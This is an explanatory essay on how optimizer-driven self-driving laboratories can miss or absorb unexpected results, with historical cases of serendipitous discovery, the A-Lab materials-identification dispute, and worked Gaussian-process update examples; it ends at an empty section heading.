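# How optimizer-driven automated experiments handle unexpected results

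## Closed-loop experiments and what an accidental discovery requires

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories to look for better catalysts, battery materials, thin films and reaction conditions, mostly where each experiment is expensive and there are too many possible recipes to try them all. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes how Sargent and colleagues had robots make metal alloy powders and test 30 catalysts in two hours. Within five weeks they had a record catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into propylene, which they estimated would have taken 60 weeks by conventional methods.

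King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the self-driving laboratory back to Eve, a robotic system for early-stage drug discovery, and defines such a laboratory as working "within a defined experimental domain". This restriction could lead a laboratory to miss accidental discoveries like penicillin, radioactivity and Teflon, which all came from results that had little to do with what the experimenter was looking for. Depending on how its loop works, a laboratory pursuing a defined goal in that domain might flag such a result or log it as one more bad data point.

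### The loop

Before the experiments begin, people choose the search space, meaning which settings the machines may vary and over what range. They also choose the objective, the number computed from each experiment that the algorithm tries to raise or lower. For example, chemists might let the machines vary a reaction's temperature from 40 to 100 °C and its time from 10 to 120 minutes, with the yield as the objective. The yield is the percentage of starting material that ends up as the wanted product. The machines will never try anything outside those ranges, and only the yield will affect what they try next. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) criticizes researchers for often glossing over how much manual work goes into these choices.

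The rest is a cycle, which Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, break into six steps:

1. Collect some initial data. Say the machines run six combinations spread over the rectangle, and the best gives a yield of 62%.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the yield at every combination nobody has tried. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction as a mean with an uncertainty.
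3. Calculate an acquisition function, a rule that turns those predictions into a score for each untried combination.
4. Pick the combination with the highest score.
5. Run it and measure the yield.
6. Add the result to the dataset, update the surrogate, and go back to step 3.

The cycle stops when the objective no longer improves or reaches a target.

A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new run should beat the best result so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. If the surrogate predicts a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the best yield so far is $y_{best}$, the score is

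$$EI = \sigma\,[Z\,\Phi(Z) + \phi(Z)], \qquad Z = \frac{\mu - y_{best}}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Suppose the surrogate predicts 64% at 80 °C and 60 minutes, close to earlier runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points. At 95 °C and 20 minutes, far from any earlier run, it predicts 58% with a standard deviation of 10. The scores come out at about 2.2 and 2.3 points. So the algorithm picks the hot, short reaction, even though its predicted yield is below the 62% already in hand, because the wide uncertainty leaves room for a large gain.

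This procedure is called Bayesian optimization. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe it as the most widely used way of choosing the next experiment. They also point out that the standard version assumes a fixed workflow, so it cannot change the planned sequence of operations halfway through because an intermediate measurement looked odd.

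Suppose the run at 95 °C yields 31%, 2.7 standard deviations below the prediction. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write every measurement as $y = f(x) + \epsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the material's true response at settings $x$ and $\epsilon$ is noise, which covers measurement error, variation between samples, instrument fluctuation and mistakes in the automated data analysis. Under this equation, the 27-point shortfall means either that the true yield at those settings is lower than the surrogate predicted or that the noise was unusually large. The equation has no term for a different reaction in the flask.

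### Four words for an odd result

Several terms for such a result are used loosely, but their differences matter for automation. An *anomaly* is a result that departs from what the model or the scientists expected, whatever its cause. The 31% yield is an anomaly even if a clogged needle caused it. An *outlier* is a data point statistically far from the model's prediction. If the flask had given the predicted 58% but the liquid had turned bright blue, a chemist at the bench would have seen an anomaly, but the yield data would have contained no outlier.

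*Novelty* is how much a new result differs from earlier ones, and a novelty score measures this without reference to the objective. *Surprise* depends on the model, and a surprise measure calculates how unexpected a result is or how much it changes the model. A first run in an untried region can be very novel but hardly surprising, because the model's uncertainty there was already wide. Repeating the 62% recipe and getting 45% is surprising but not very novel, since the surrogate had good grounds for predicting something near 62%, but other runs may well have given 45%.

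Some systems measure novelty against the published literature instead of one laboratory's data. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (Yao, Samantray and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns microscope images and spectra into written claims, uses a language-model agent to search the literature for each claim, and grades the claim's novelty from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (groundbreaking). Many results that are new to one dataset would get a 1 because they are already textbook knowledge.

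### Accident and sagacity

Serendipity is a valuable discovery that requires both an unplanned event and someone who recognizes its importance. Horace Walpole coined the word in 1754 for discoveries that people make "by accidents and sagacity" while looking for something else, according to *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity* (2022). *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) still defines it by both parts, an unexpected event and a person with the right skills to notice it and make the most of it.

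Nobody knows how much of science depends on accidental discovery. Ross and colleagues cite three estimates. In a collection of scientists' own accounts of their most cited papers, 8.3% attributed the discovery to serendipity. The figure was 17% in a survey of more than 3,000 researchers and 33% in a paper on cancer drugs. These estimates come from different populations, so the spread isn't surprising, but Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they share a bias, because people tell such stories only when they end well. The rates therefore don't show how many unexpected results were discarded, which we would need to know to judge whether machines do worse than people.

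Two cases have good first-hand accounts, and in both of them the work of noticing fell to more than one person.

**Teflon.** In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, was trying to make a new refrigerant. In *Roy J. Plunkett* (Bohning, 1986), Plunkett recalled that he had prepared about 100 pounds of tetrafluoroethylene gas and stored it in some fifty small cylinders kept cold with dry ice. On 6 April his assistant, Jack Rebok, opened the valve on one and nothing came out. Rebok asked whether they had used up the gas. Plunkett thought not, and the scale under the cylinder showed that it still held material. They let a wire down through the valve, then took the valve off and shook out a white powder.

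Chemists at the time believed that this molecule would not polymerize, that is, link up into long chains. Both men first thought they would have to start over. But Plunkett also tested whether anything in the laboratory would dissolve the powder, doing some of the tests that same day, and nothing did. He then sealed more of the gas in glass tubes to make it polymerize on purpose, and it did so under every condition he tried. Colleagues in another DuPont department worked out how to mold the polymer. So Rebok noticed that the gas was missing, the scale showed that its weight was still in the cylinder, and Plunkett saw that the powder was worth studying. The date the cylinder was cut open is less certain. MRS Bulletin's *Historical Note* (2006) reports that Plunkett cut it open that same day, but Plunkett could not remember the date and recalled no mention of the cutting in his notebook entries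 for 6 and 8 April.

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, later Bell Burnell, was a PhD student at Cambridge when she discovered pulsars with a radio telescope that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed to pick out quasars, the very bright centers of distant galaxies. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, Bell Burnell (1979) recalls that the telescope produced 96 feet of paper chart a day and that she analyzed all of it by hand. The group had decided not to computerize the output at first, partly because a person can recognize signals of different character and it is hard to program a computer to do the same.

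Six or eight weeks into her sky survey, Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed a bit of "scruff" that looked like neither a quasar nor man-made interference, and realized she had seen it before from the same patch of sky. *Reflections on the Discovery of Pulsars* (Bell Burnell, 2009) reports that it took up half a centimeter of the 128 meters of chart generated by one complete scan of the sky. She and Hewish decided to record the source at a higher chart speed, but for weeks she got only receiver noise. On 28 November, the pen drew a string of pulses at regular intervals of 1⅓ seconds.

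Hewish first thought the pulses must be man-made, which Bell Burnell calls a sensible response. But the source kept time with the stars rather than the terrestrial day, which counted against interference from the ground. Two colleagues, Scott and Collins, picked it up on another telescope with its own receiver, which ruled out an instrument fault. A third, John Pilkington, measured how the signal had spread out on its way through space and placed the source well outside the solar system. The check on the second telescope nearly failed. In an interview for the University of Cambridge's *Journeys of Discovery*, Bell Burnell recalls standing by its recorder while nothing happened. They had miscalculated when the signal would appear by five minutes, and she thinks they would all have gone home if the error had been twenty-five.

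### Four conditions

Ross and colleagues find three ingredients in the pulsar story: the accidental observation, someone marking it as notable, and someone with the expertise and contacts to make the most of it. For automated laboratories it helps to split the "accidental observation" in two, because things can happen inside a machine that no sensor picks up. That leaves four conditions:

1. The odd event has to occur.
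2. An instrument or a person has to record it.
3. Someone, or some program, has to recognize it as worth attention.
4. Someone has to follow it up.

Each condition can fail separately. Whether the accident occurs depends on what people set out to do. Plunkett said that chemists had previously had tetrafluoroethylene only a few grams at a time, and fifty stored cylinders gave it many more chances to polymerize. The other conditions failed in stories Bell Burnell has collected from astronomers who nearly found pulsars before she did. In 1957, a visitor to a public night at the McDonald Observatory reported that one of the stars in the Crab Nebula was blinking rapidly. Elliott Moore, who was helping out that night, looked but could not see it and put it down to scintillation, the ordinary twinkling of starlight. There was no record of the blinking beyond what the visitor saw. In the mid-1960s,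 an observer on a European radio survey saw a chart pen start sweeping rhythmically across the paper in the early hours, thumped the recorder, and went home when the sweeping stopped. The pen had been tracing a pulsar, but the observer took the trace for a fault and wrote nothing in the log, so nobody went back to look.

Follow-up failed for Charles Schisler, a US Air Force technician at a missile warning station in Alaska. In 1967 and 1968 he found fourteen radio sources with the station's radars, and astronomers have since identified ten or eleven of them as pulsars. His superiors did not see the significance, and he was unable to publish.

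We know about all of these near misses because someone else discovered pulsars, which let people reinterpret what they had seen. Odd results that were never explained don't get recorded as near misses, so human laboratories have probably missed more discoveries than the record suggests.

### Two expectations

Some people expect optimizing laboratories to miss the kinds of results that led to past discoveries. The oldest version of this view is that machines in general cannot revolutionize science because they operate within a set of instructions. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) reports this as the pessimistic view. A more specific version concerns the objective being optimized. *What would it take for AI to discover penicillin*, an essay written after a 2026 conference on AI and science, imagines an automated laboratory that redesigns the DNA in bacteria to maximize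 the output of some chemical. One design codes for a powerful new antibiotic, which kills the bacteria. The system logs a yield of 0% and learns to avoid similar designs. Running more experiments wouldn't obviously help. Another essay, *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, argues that scale "changes resolution, not perspective", since a larger search inside the same framework still leaves out whatever the framework cannot represent.

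The opposite expectation is that running more experiments, with complete records, will catch more unexpected results than people did. The Princeton chemist David MacMillan's doctoral work had turned on two unforeseen reactions in six years, or one every three years. One reaction a day for three years comes to nearly 1,100, so MacMillan reckoned that running that many in a single day would put the odds in favor of a discovery, as Princeton University's *Princeton technique puts chemistry breakthroughs on the fast track* (2011) reports. (If such discoveries arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 63%.) The approach worked at least once. In *Discovery of an α-Amino C–H Arylation Reaction*, McNally, Prier and MacMillan (2011) evaluated a large number of random reactions with an automated workflow and found a new way of joining two common classes of molecule. This is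 good evidence that automation can make odd events occur more often, but weaker evidence about optimizers, because the reactions were random and not chosen by an acquisition function that avoids unpromising ones. A discovery also depends on someone recognizing the unexpected result, which MacMillan's calculation leaves out.

Complete records would include the failed reactions that published chemistry hides by favoring successes. The Solvay Institutes (2025) suggest that self-driving laboratories could close this gap if enough chemists adopt them. Researchers also return to old records. After Bell Burnell learned to recognize the signal she called "scruff", she went back through several miles of chart to see what she had missed. A machine can do that much faster, and astronomy now produces more data than people can scan by eye.

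Much of the disagreement is over which condition is the bottleneck. Optimists mostly cite evidence that unexpected results occur and are recorded, while pessimists worry mainly about whether they will be recognized and followed up. Bell Burnell's remarks support both sides. In the Cambridge interview she says that with a computer "we would never have programmed it to look for something so unexpected". Yet when asked in Research Features' *Pulsars and prizes* (2025) how she would approach the PhD today, she said that the data would go straight into a computer, and that a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, "turns up periodic things beautifully". These remarks are compatible, because the transform will pick out a faint regular pulse that a tired student might miss, but only if somebody has decided to look for regular pulses, and in the summer of 1967 nobody had a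 reason to.

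## What the search space, the instruments and the objective leave out

A test for outliers only works on numbers that have reached the dataset. A self-driving laboratory can lose an unexpected result before then. The machines may never run the experiment that would produce it, the instruments may not record the unexpected part, or the software that computes the objective may discard it. A better surrogate model won't recover results lost in these ways. People make most of the choices that lead to these losses before the first run, often for good reasons such as cost.

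### Settings outside the search space

In the earlier example, the machines could not heat the reaction above 100 °C. If the mixture does something remarkable at 130 °C, or in another solvent, the campaign will miss it. Wider ranges and extra settings are easy to specify but take more experiments to search. With ten levels per setting, two settings make 100 combinations and six make a million. Bayesian optimization needs far fewer runs than a full grid, but with each added setting, the surrogate still has to model a larger space from the same number of runs.

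The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, failed to make 17 of its target compounds. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, report that slow reactions hindered 11 of them. Chemists have standard remedies for slow reactions, such as heating the powder for longer or regrinding it partway through, but these were outside the algorithm's search space. After people reground the failed products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed, by the team's count.

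Schrier, Norquist and colleagues (2023), in *In Pursuit of the Exceptional*, use a simple formula to show what more experiments can and cannot do. If each of $N$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose one setting in a thousand gives an exceptional material, so $p = 0.001$. A campaign of 100 random trials then has a 9.5% chance of finding one, 1,000 trials have a 63% chance, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. Raising $p$ to 0.01 would help the 100-trial campaign about as much as running ten times as many trials. But if the search space contains no exceptional material, $p$ is zero, and so is the chance of finding one, however many trials are run. MacMillan's estimate for random reactions used the same calculation with $p$ at about one in 1,100, and it relied on the reactions coming from a space that did contain discoveries.

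Schrier and colleagues cite drug discovery in the 1980s, when chemists began making very large numbers of compounds at once but had few clinical successes. They say success also required the computational methods of the 1990s, which raised $p$. They conclude that $p$ ultimately depends on how people frame the problem.

The formula assumes that $p$ stays constant, which isn't true of a closed loop. Ideally $p$ rises as the surrogate learns, though Schrier and colleagues note that badly implemented loops have lowered it. They argue that the outcome depends on the shape of the landscape, meaning how the measured property changes as the settings change. On a smooth landscape a decent result suggests that better ones are nearby, much as a golfer can read the slope of a green. Most successes of machine learning in materials science have been on landscapes like this. Exceptional materials are more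 often isolated spikes, where a small change in composition or processing destroys the effect and the neighboring results give no hint of it. So the authors think that current methods are well suited to optimization but not to finding exceptional materials. (Two of the four own equity in a company that makes experiment-planning software, so they aren't hostile to automation.)

Schrier and colleagues' main case is the cuprates, copper-containing ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Before 1986, superconductor research had concentrated on metals, and ceramics are generally insulators. Schrier and colleagues describe a model, trained on materials that superconduct only at low temperatures, that wrongly put every cuprate in that group. Another model, trained without cuprates, rated them as below-average superconductors. But they also cite a study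 that picked whichever material its model was least certain about and found the high-temperature superconductors, including cuprates, in about a third of the experiments that random search needed.

That last result suggests that the acquisition function matters a great deal and that exceptional materials can sometimes be found. But the method could find the cuprates only if they were among the candidates, and a search space drawn up in 1985 around metal alloys would have left them out. Most of this evidence also comes from models run on existing data, so it applies less to laboratories that can make new samples as they go.

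### Conditions and signals that nobody recorded

An experiment can also go somewhere interesting without leaving a usable record. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, give the example of humidity and the batch numbers of materials, which may not be required fields in a laboratory's database until a keen researcher notices that they matter. By then the earlier runs are missing the information. (Later sections describe a droplet robot whose results depended on an unrecorded temperature, and a perovskite study in which humidity mattered.)

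Some recorded conditions are also wrong. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the conditions a program commands from those the sample experiences and those the instruments observe. Suppose the program commands 95 °C but a worn heater brings the flask only to 88 °C, while a sensor in the heating block reads 95 °C. The dataset will record anything unusual that happens at 88 °C as happening at 95 °C, and anyone who repeats the run on a working heater will fail to reproduce it.

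A laboratory can also miss a result because it records only what its detectors pick up. If a by-product glows under ultraviolet light but the instruments measure only the amount of intended product, nobody will learn about the glow. Plunkett and Rebok could tell that the cylinder that released no gas was not empty because it stood on a scale. An automated setup that logged only gas flow would have recorded the cylinder as empty.

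The formula above extends to this loss. If the instruments capture the odd feature with probability $r$, the chance of recording it at least once in $N$ trials is $1 - (1 - pr)^N$. With $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 trials, that chance is 63% if the instruments always capture the feature, 9.5% if they capture it one time in ten, and zero if there is no suitable detector.

Automation may well do better than people here, at least for quantities that somebody thought to measure. A machine logs its failed runs as readily as its successes, while the observer who thumped the chart recorder wrote nothing down. Schrier and colleagues base one of their recommendations on this advantage. They borrow the "principle of limited sloppiness" from Max Delbrück, who held that very sloppy work is never reproducible, but someone who is "just a little sloppy" may see something startling and then pin it down.

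An automated laboratory can introduce sloppiness actively, by adding randomness to the experimental plan, or passively, by letting the room's temperature and humidity drift and treating the drift as a natural experiment. Some learning algorithms already use the active kind, usually taking the best-looking action but occasionally a random one. Small variations in the settings are easy to arrange but unlikely to lead to large improvements. Swapping a reagent or changing a step is more promising, though someone usually has to program it deliberately.

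All of this depends on a complete record of what happened. Without one, nobody can repeat a startling result from a sloppy run. Schrier and colleagues also advise measuring as many properties as possible, including those unrelated to the project, and storing them in public databases. They again use the cuprates as an example, since conductivity measurements had revealed metallic behavior in oxides of lanthanum, barium and copper before anyone found superconductivity there.

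Any one campaign is still unlikely to hit anything exceptional. If a laboratory gives 5% of a 200-run campaign to random settings, those ten runs have about a 1% chance of doing so at $p = 0.001$. So limited sloppiness makes most sense as a policy across many campaigns that share their records, and it's harder to justify to a team with a deadline and money for 200 experiments.

### One number from a whole measurement

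Even a complete record doesn't help the optimizer if the objective uses only a small part of it. Suppose an instrument measures light absorption at 1,000 wavelengths, giving a list of intensities $s$. The software computes the yield as a weighted sum $y = w \cdot s$, where the weights $w$ are large around the product's peak and zero elsewhere. If something unexpected adds a change $d$ to the spectrum, the computed yield becomes $w \cdot s + w \cdot d$, which is the same as before whenever $w \cdot d = 0$. Because the yield is a single weighted sum of 1,000 intensities, the spectrum can change in 999 independent ways without affecting it, for example by gaining a large new peak far from the product's peak.

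The earlier thought experiment about bacterial fermentation, in which one DNA design codes for an antibiotic that kills the culture, shows how this could hide a discovery. Several quite different events would give the same value of the objective:

| What happened in the vessel | Yield of the chemical | Biomass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new DNA codes for an enzyme that doesn't work | 0% | Normal |
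| The new DNA codes for an antibiotic that kills the bacteria | 0% | Near zero |
| A pump failed and the bacteria starved | 0% | Near zero |

An optimizer that receives only the yield can't distinguish a faulty enzyme from a culture killed by an antibiotic or a broken pump, because all three give zero. A biomass reading, which shows how much living material the vessel contains, would identify the faulty enzyme, but telling the antibiotic from the broken pump would require running the design again alongside an ordinary culture. The optimizer is not set up to do this, since the zero lowers its predictions for similar designs and it tests different ones instead. Avoiding bad results also leaves few chances to see the same one twice, and Jocelyn Bell Burnell recognized her "scruff" partly because she had seen it before.

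Adding biomass to the objective would probably make things worse. A dead culture would get the worst possible score on both yield and biomass, so the algorithm would avoid those conditions even more strongly. The extension of Bayesian optimization that Torresi and Friederich propose, which bases decisions on measurements taken partway through a workflow, has a similar limitation. It could use an early biomass reading to predict the final yield, but the sensible decision for a dying culture would then be to abandon it sooner. It would help to log biomass and have a person or a separate program check it, whatever the yield.

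Xu and colleagues argue that a badly executed experiment and a badly chosen one both lower a single reward, so researchers cannot tell from the reward whether to fix the execution or the choice of experiment. They add that tuning a system on this reward can raise its throughput without improving the evidence for its scientific claims.

### A closed list of answers

Software that identifies materials can discard information in a similar way, by forcing each measurement into a known category. The best-documented example is again the A-Lab. The original 2023 paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets were crystals that computer calculations had predicted to be stable.

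The A-Lab checked its products by X-ray diffraction. The regularly spaced atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles, so each structure produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. Szymanski and colleagues describe how the software turned a pattern into a verdict:

1. For each target, it collected known structures that share elements with the target from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), and added the predicted structure of the target itself.
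2. It simulated 200 slightly distorted patterns for each structure and trained a neural network on them.
3. It ran 100 randomly thinned versions of the network on the measured pattern. The most common answer became the identification, and the share of versions that agreed became the confidence.
4. A second program carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.
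5. If the target made up more than half of the product, the synthesis counted as a success. Otherwise the laboratory went on to another recipe, if it had one left.

The analysis had no category for a compound that was neither the target nor in the database, so such a compound could only show up as low confidence, a poor fit or a wrong name. People did examine poor fits by hand, so an unknown compound could still have been noticed. But the system was optimizing the target's share, which an unknown by-product would only have lowered.

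Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the identifications one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Among 36 claimed successes they found at least one of four errors in 35:

- In 24 cases there was no evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known disordered version of the compound existed.
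- In 18 cases the fit was so poor that it proved nothing.
- In 8 cases the structure used for the fit was different from the predicted one.
- In 3 cases the compound was already in the ICSD.

The most common error came from the predictions, which give each element its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, and chemists have known many of these disordered crystals for decades. In Mg₃NiO₄, for example, the predicted order should produce an extra X-ray diffraction peak at about 21.1°, but the measured pattern doesn't have it. Leeman and colleagues think the sample was an ordinary mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. They judged five other products to be known relatives of the pigment Naples Yellow. For some of these, the predicted and known structures can barely be told apart by X-ray diffraction.

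The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published figures, which weakens their case, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. Still, the original team has since withdrawn the part of its claim that attracted most attention. In an *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they intended "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analyzed the patterns by hand and upheld 36 of 40 reported successes, with four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been included in the training data by mistake, which leaves 36 successes from 57 targets. The paper's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

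The two teams still disagree about how many targets the A-Lab made, mostly because the corrected paper counts partially disordered versions as successes. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, counting a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They tried to make 34 predicted compounds themselves. Three clearly met that definition, and ten came out as disordered relatives of the prediction.

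This dispute was about false discoveries, but the same design could also miss real ones. Software that mainly estimates how much of the target a sample contains can mistake a familiar material for the target, and it can record an unfamiliar one as a failed attempt. Leeman and colleagues call looking only for confirming evidence a "positive testing strategy" and consider it inadequate in a field with so many known materials.

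Researchers have made the list of candidates less restrictive in several ways. Di Gianluca and colleagues fitted both ordered and disordered models to their patterns and left four of the 34 targets in an "unresolved" category. In *LLM-guided phase diagram construction through high-throughput experimentation* (2026), the researchers isolated a single crystal of an unknown material labeled "X" and worked out its structure with a more informative X-ray measurement. For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), software drew candidates from four databases, and a diffraction specialist then checked every result against alternative explanations.

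These checks take time and skill, and fully automatic analysis still has limitations. The laboratory in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) compares its diffraction patterns with ICSD structures and the target structure. It identified the major components of every sample but sometimes fitted minor impurities poorly, and a small amount of an unexpected by-product would look like a minor impurity. Keeping the raw data lets researchers check the analysis later. *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset from the A-Lab, includes 1,351 raw diffraction scans of 1,035 samples as well as the software's interpretations, so critics of that work won't have to read data off the figures.

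### Widening the search space during a campaign

One reply is that the search space doesn't have to stay fixed. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploration, which tests uncertain candidates that the search can already reach, from discovery, which changes what it can reach. Testing an untried temperature between 40 and 100 °C is exploration in this sense, and adding an unlisted solvent is discovery.

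In their method, a language model proposes new candidates, such as molecules or protein sequences, and edits old ones. A surrogate model predicts each candidate's score with an uncertainty, and an acquisition function selects candidates for resource-intensive evaluation. The results update the surrogate and guide the next proposals, so the pool can grow to include candidates that weren't in the initial list. On a molecular design task with several objectives, the method beat classical Bayesian optimization by 63% and a language model alone by 62% on a measure of the quality of the trade-offs found. A method like this can raise $p$ in Schrier's formula above zero.

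This is not yet standard, even among systems that use language models. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) puts an agent in charge of the optimizer but still assumes a well-defined space of bounded numbers and fixed categories. It leaves open-ended spaces to future work.

In one physical laboratory experiment, the need for a wider search space became clear during the run. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a language-model agent to mix a liquid with a contact angle (the angle at which a droplet meets a surface) of 65° ± 1°. After correcting a measurement failure midway, the agent brought the angle down from 71.4° to 67.8°. It then inferred that the available reagents probably could not reach the target and recommended changing the formulation. An ordinary optimizer would have kept searching the same reagents until its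 budget ran out.

In that case, the objective stayed short of its target, which signaled that something was missing. A campaign that is going well gives no such signal. *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised* suggests that truly unexpected behavior is often a sign that the space lacks a dimension, and that such behavior has historically looked like contamination or a failed experiment. If so, the most useful hints about how to widen the space may be in the runs an optimizer has least reason to revisit.

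The hardware also limits how far a laboratory can widen its search. A language model can propose regrinding a powder halfway through heating, but at the A-Lab people had to do that by hand. A longer list of candidates also doesn't add a detector or change what the laboratory is trying to maximize. Yu and colleagues say that their definition of discovery doesn't cover problems where nobody can yet specify the search space, the evaluation procedure or the objective. In the fermentation example, their method might propose a DNA design that no biologist had considered and that codes for an antibiotic, but with yield as the only score, the design would still be recorded as having zero yield.

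## How a surrogate model absorbs an unexpected measurement

A surrogate model has to combine each new measurement with all the earlier ones. A standard Gaussian process averages its prediction with the new reading, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. It uses the same rule whether the reading was expected or nearly impossible.

### One reading, worked through

Suppose the surrogate predicts an objective of 50 at some setting, with a standard deviation of 3, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 4. The machines run the experiment and the instrument reads 90. At that setting the update is

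$$\mu_{new} = \mu + g\,(y - \mu), \qquad \sigma_{new}^2 = (1 - g)\,\sigma^2, \qquad g = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_{noise}^2}$$

The weight $g$ is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, so the prediction moves 36% of the way to the reading, from 50 to 64.4. The variance falls from 9 to 5.76, so the new standard deviation is 2.4.

The model's uncertainty is lower after the reading of 90 than before it, even though the model's own assumptions made such a reading extremely unlikely. Under those assumptions, readings at this setting should scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 (the square root of 9 + 16). A reading of 90 is eight standard deviations out, which should happen about once in 800 trillion experiments.

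The reason is visible in the general formulas, which Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, set out for any number of measurements:

$$\mu(x) = m + k^\top (K + \sigma_{noise}^2 I)^{-1} (y - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k^\top (K + \sigma_{noise}^2 I)^{-1} k$$

Here $m$ is the mean the model assumed before seeing any data (taken as constant), $K$ holds the covariances between the settings already measured, and $k$ holds the covariances between those settings and the new one. The measured values $y$ appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance, so as long as the model's parameters stay fixed, its uncertainty depends on which settings were measured, not on the results. A reading of 10, 50 or 90 would leave the same standard deviation of 2.4. A laboratory that always ran the most uncertain setting, with fixed parameters,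 would carry out the same sequence of experiments whatever results it got.

The unexpected measurement also changes predictions at other settings. If a neighboring setting had the same prediction of 50 ± 3, and the correlation between the two was 0.8, its prediction rises to 61.5 and its standard deviation drops to 2.6. Altamirano and colleagues show that the influence of a single bad reading on a standard Gaussian process grows without bound as the reading becomes more extreme. For example, a broken sensor that returned 1,050 would lift the prediction at the measured setting to 410.

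### Refitting the noise

In practice, most algorithms re-estimate the model's parameters as data arrive, usually by choosing the values that maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to all the readings together. An unexpected reading can change the model's uncertainty by changing these estimates.

The unexpected reading may raise the fitted noise. Suppose the model has only three other readings in the region, with the usual scatter of 4. The root-mean-square error including the new reading is then about 20. With noise of 20, the weight $g$ drops to 9/409, and the reading of 90 moves the prediction by only about 0.9. With 19 ordinary readings instead of three, the noise is about 10 and the prediction moves by 3.5. A longer record therefore limits the rise in the noise estimate but lets the odd reading move the prediction more.

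The higher noise level applies to every reading, including the good ones. An ordinary reading of 56 would have moved the prediction by 2.2 before the refit, but moves it by only 0.1 afterwards. In a small campaign, one strange result can therefore slow the model's learning from all its data.

A model can instead allow for occasional large errors by giving measurement error a Student-t distribution. This distribution looks like a normal curve in the middle but has much heavier tails, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy they are. With 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 4, the reading of 90 moves the prediction by about 1.1, while a reading of 60 moves it by about 2.6. Beyond some point, a more extreme reading has less influence because the model treats it as more likely to be an error. The standard deviation stays at about 3, so the prediction doesn't become more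 certain.

This protection can also make the model slow to respond to a repeated result. If the laboratory measured 90 twice at the same setting, the standard model's prediction would move by 21 points. The Student-t model's prediction would move by about 2.3, because its initial uncertainty around 50 is very small and it treats the two readings as independent errors. Its prediction would move faster only if refitting also increased that initial uncertainty.

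### Refitting the length scale

The model can instead fit the reading as a real effect. A Gaussian process has a length scale, the distance over which results at different settings stay similar. A long length scale produces a smooth surface, which makes a lone 90 among 50s improbable, while a short one allows a narrow peak.

Which explanation wins depends on the other data. To see how, compare two simple models of the region:

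- **Noise:** the true response is flat at 50, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20.
- **Structure:** the true response varies over short distances with a standard deviation of 20, and the noise is 4.

A single reading of 90 hardly distinguishes the structure model from the noise model, since it is only about 6% more likely under the structure model. A second reading at almost the same setting distinguishes them much better. If it is 88, the pair is about 23 times more likely under the structure model, but if it is 50, the pair is several billion times more likely under the noise model.

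Refitting therefore tends to shorten the length scale when something keeps the noise estimate low, such as a second high reading beside the first, close agreement between repeated runs elsewhere, or a noise level fixed by hand. Otherwise, refitting may either shorten the length scale or raise the noise estimate. The structure model above predicts 88.5 after one reading of 90.

| How the model treats the reading | Prediction after a reading of 60 | Prediction after a reading of 90 |
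| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal noise of 4, parameters fixed | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| Noise refitted to 20 | 50.2 | 50.9 |
| Student-t noise | 52.6 | 51.1 |
| Short length scale, real structure | 59.6 | 88.5 |

Schrier and colleagues think exceptional materials are usually isolated spikes, and the last row would be the right response to those. But a standard kernel has the same length scale everywhere in the search space, so shortening it to fit one peak makes every other measurement less informative about its surroundings. None of the rows involves investigating what physically happened in the experiment.

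### Good surprises, bad surprises and unmeasured ones

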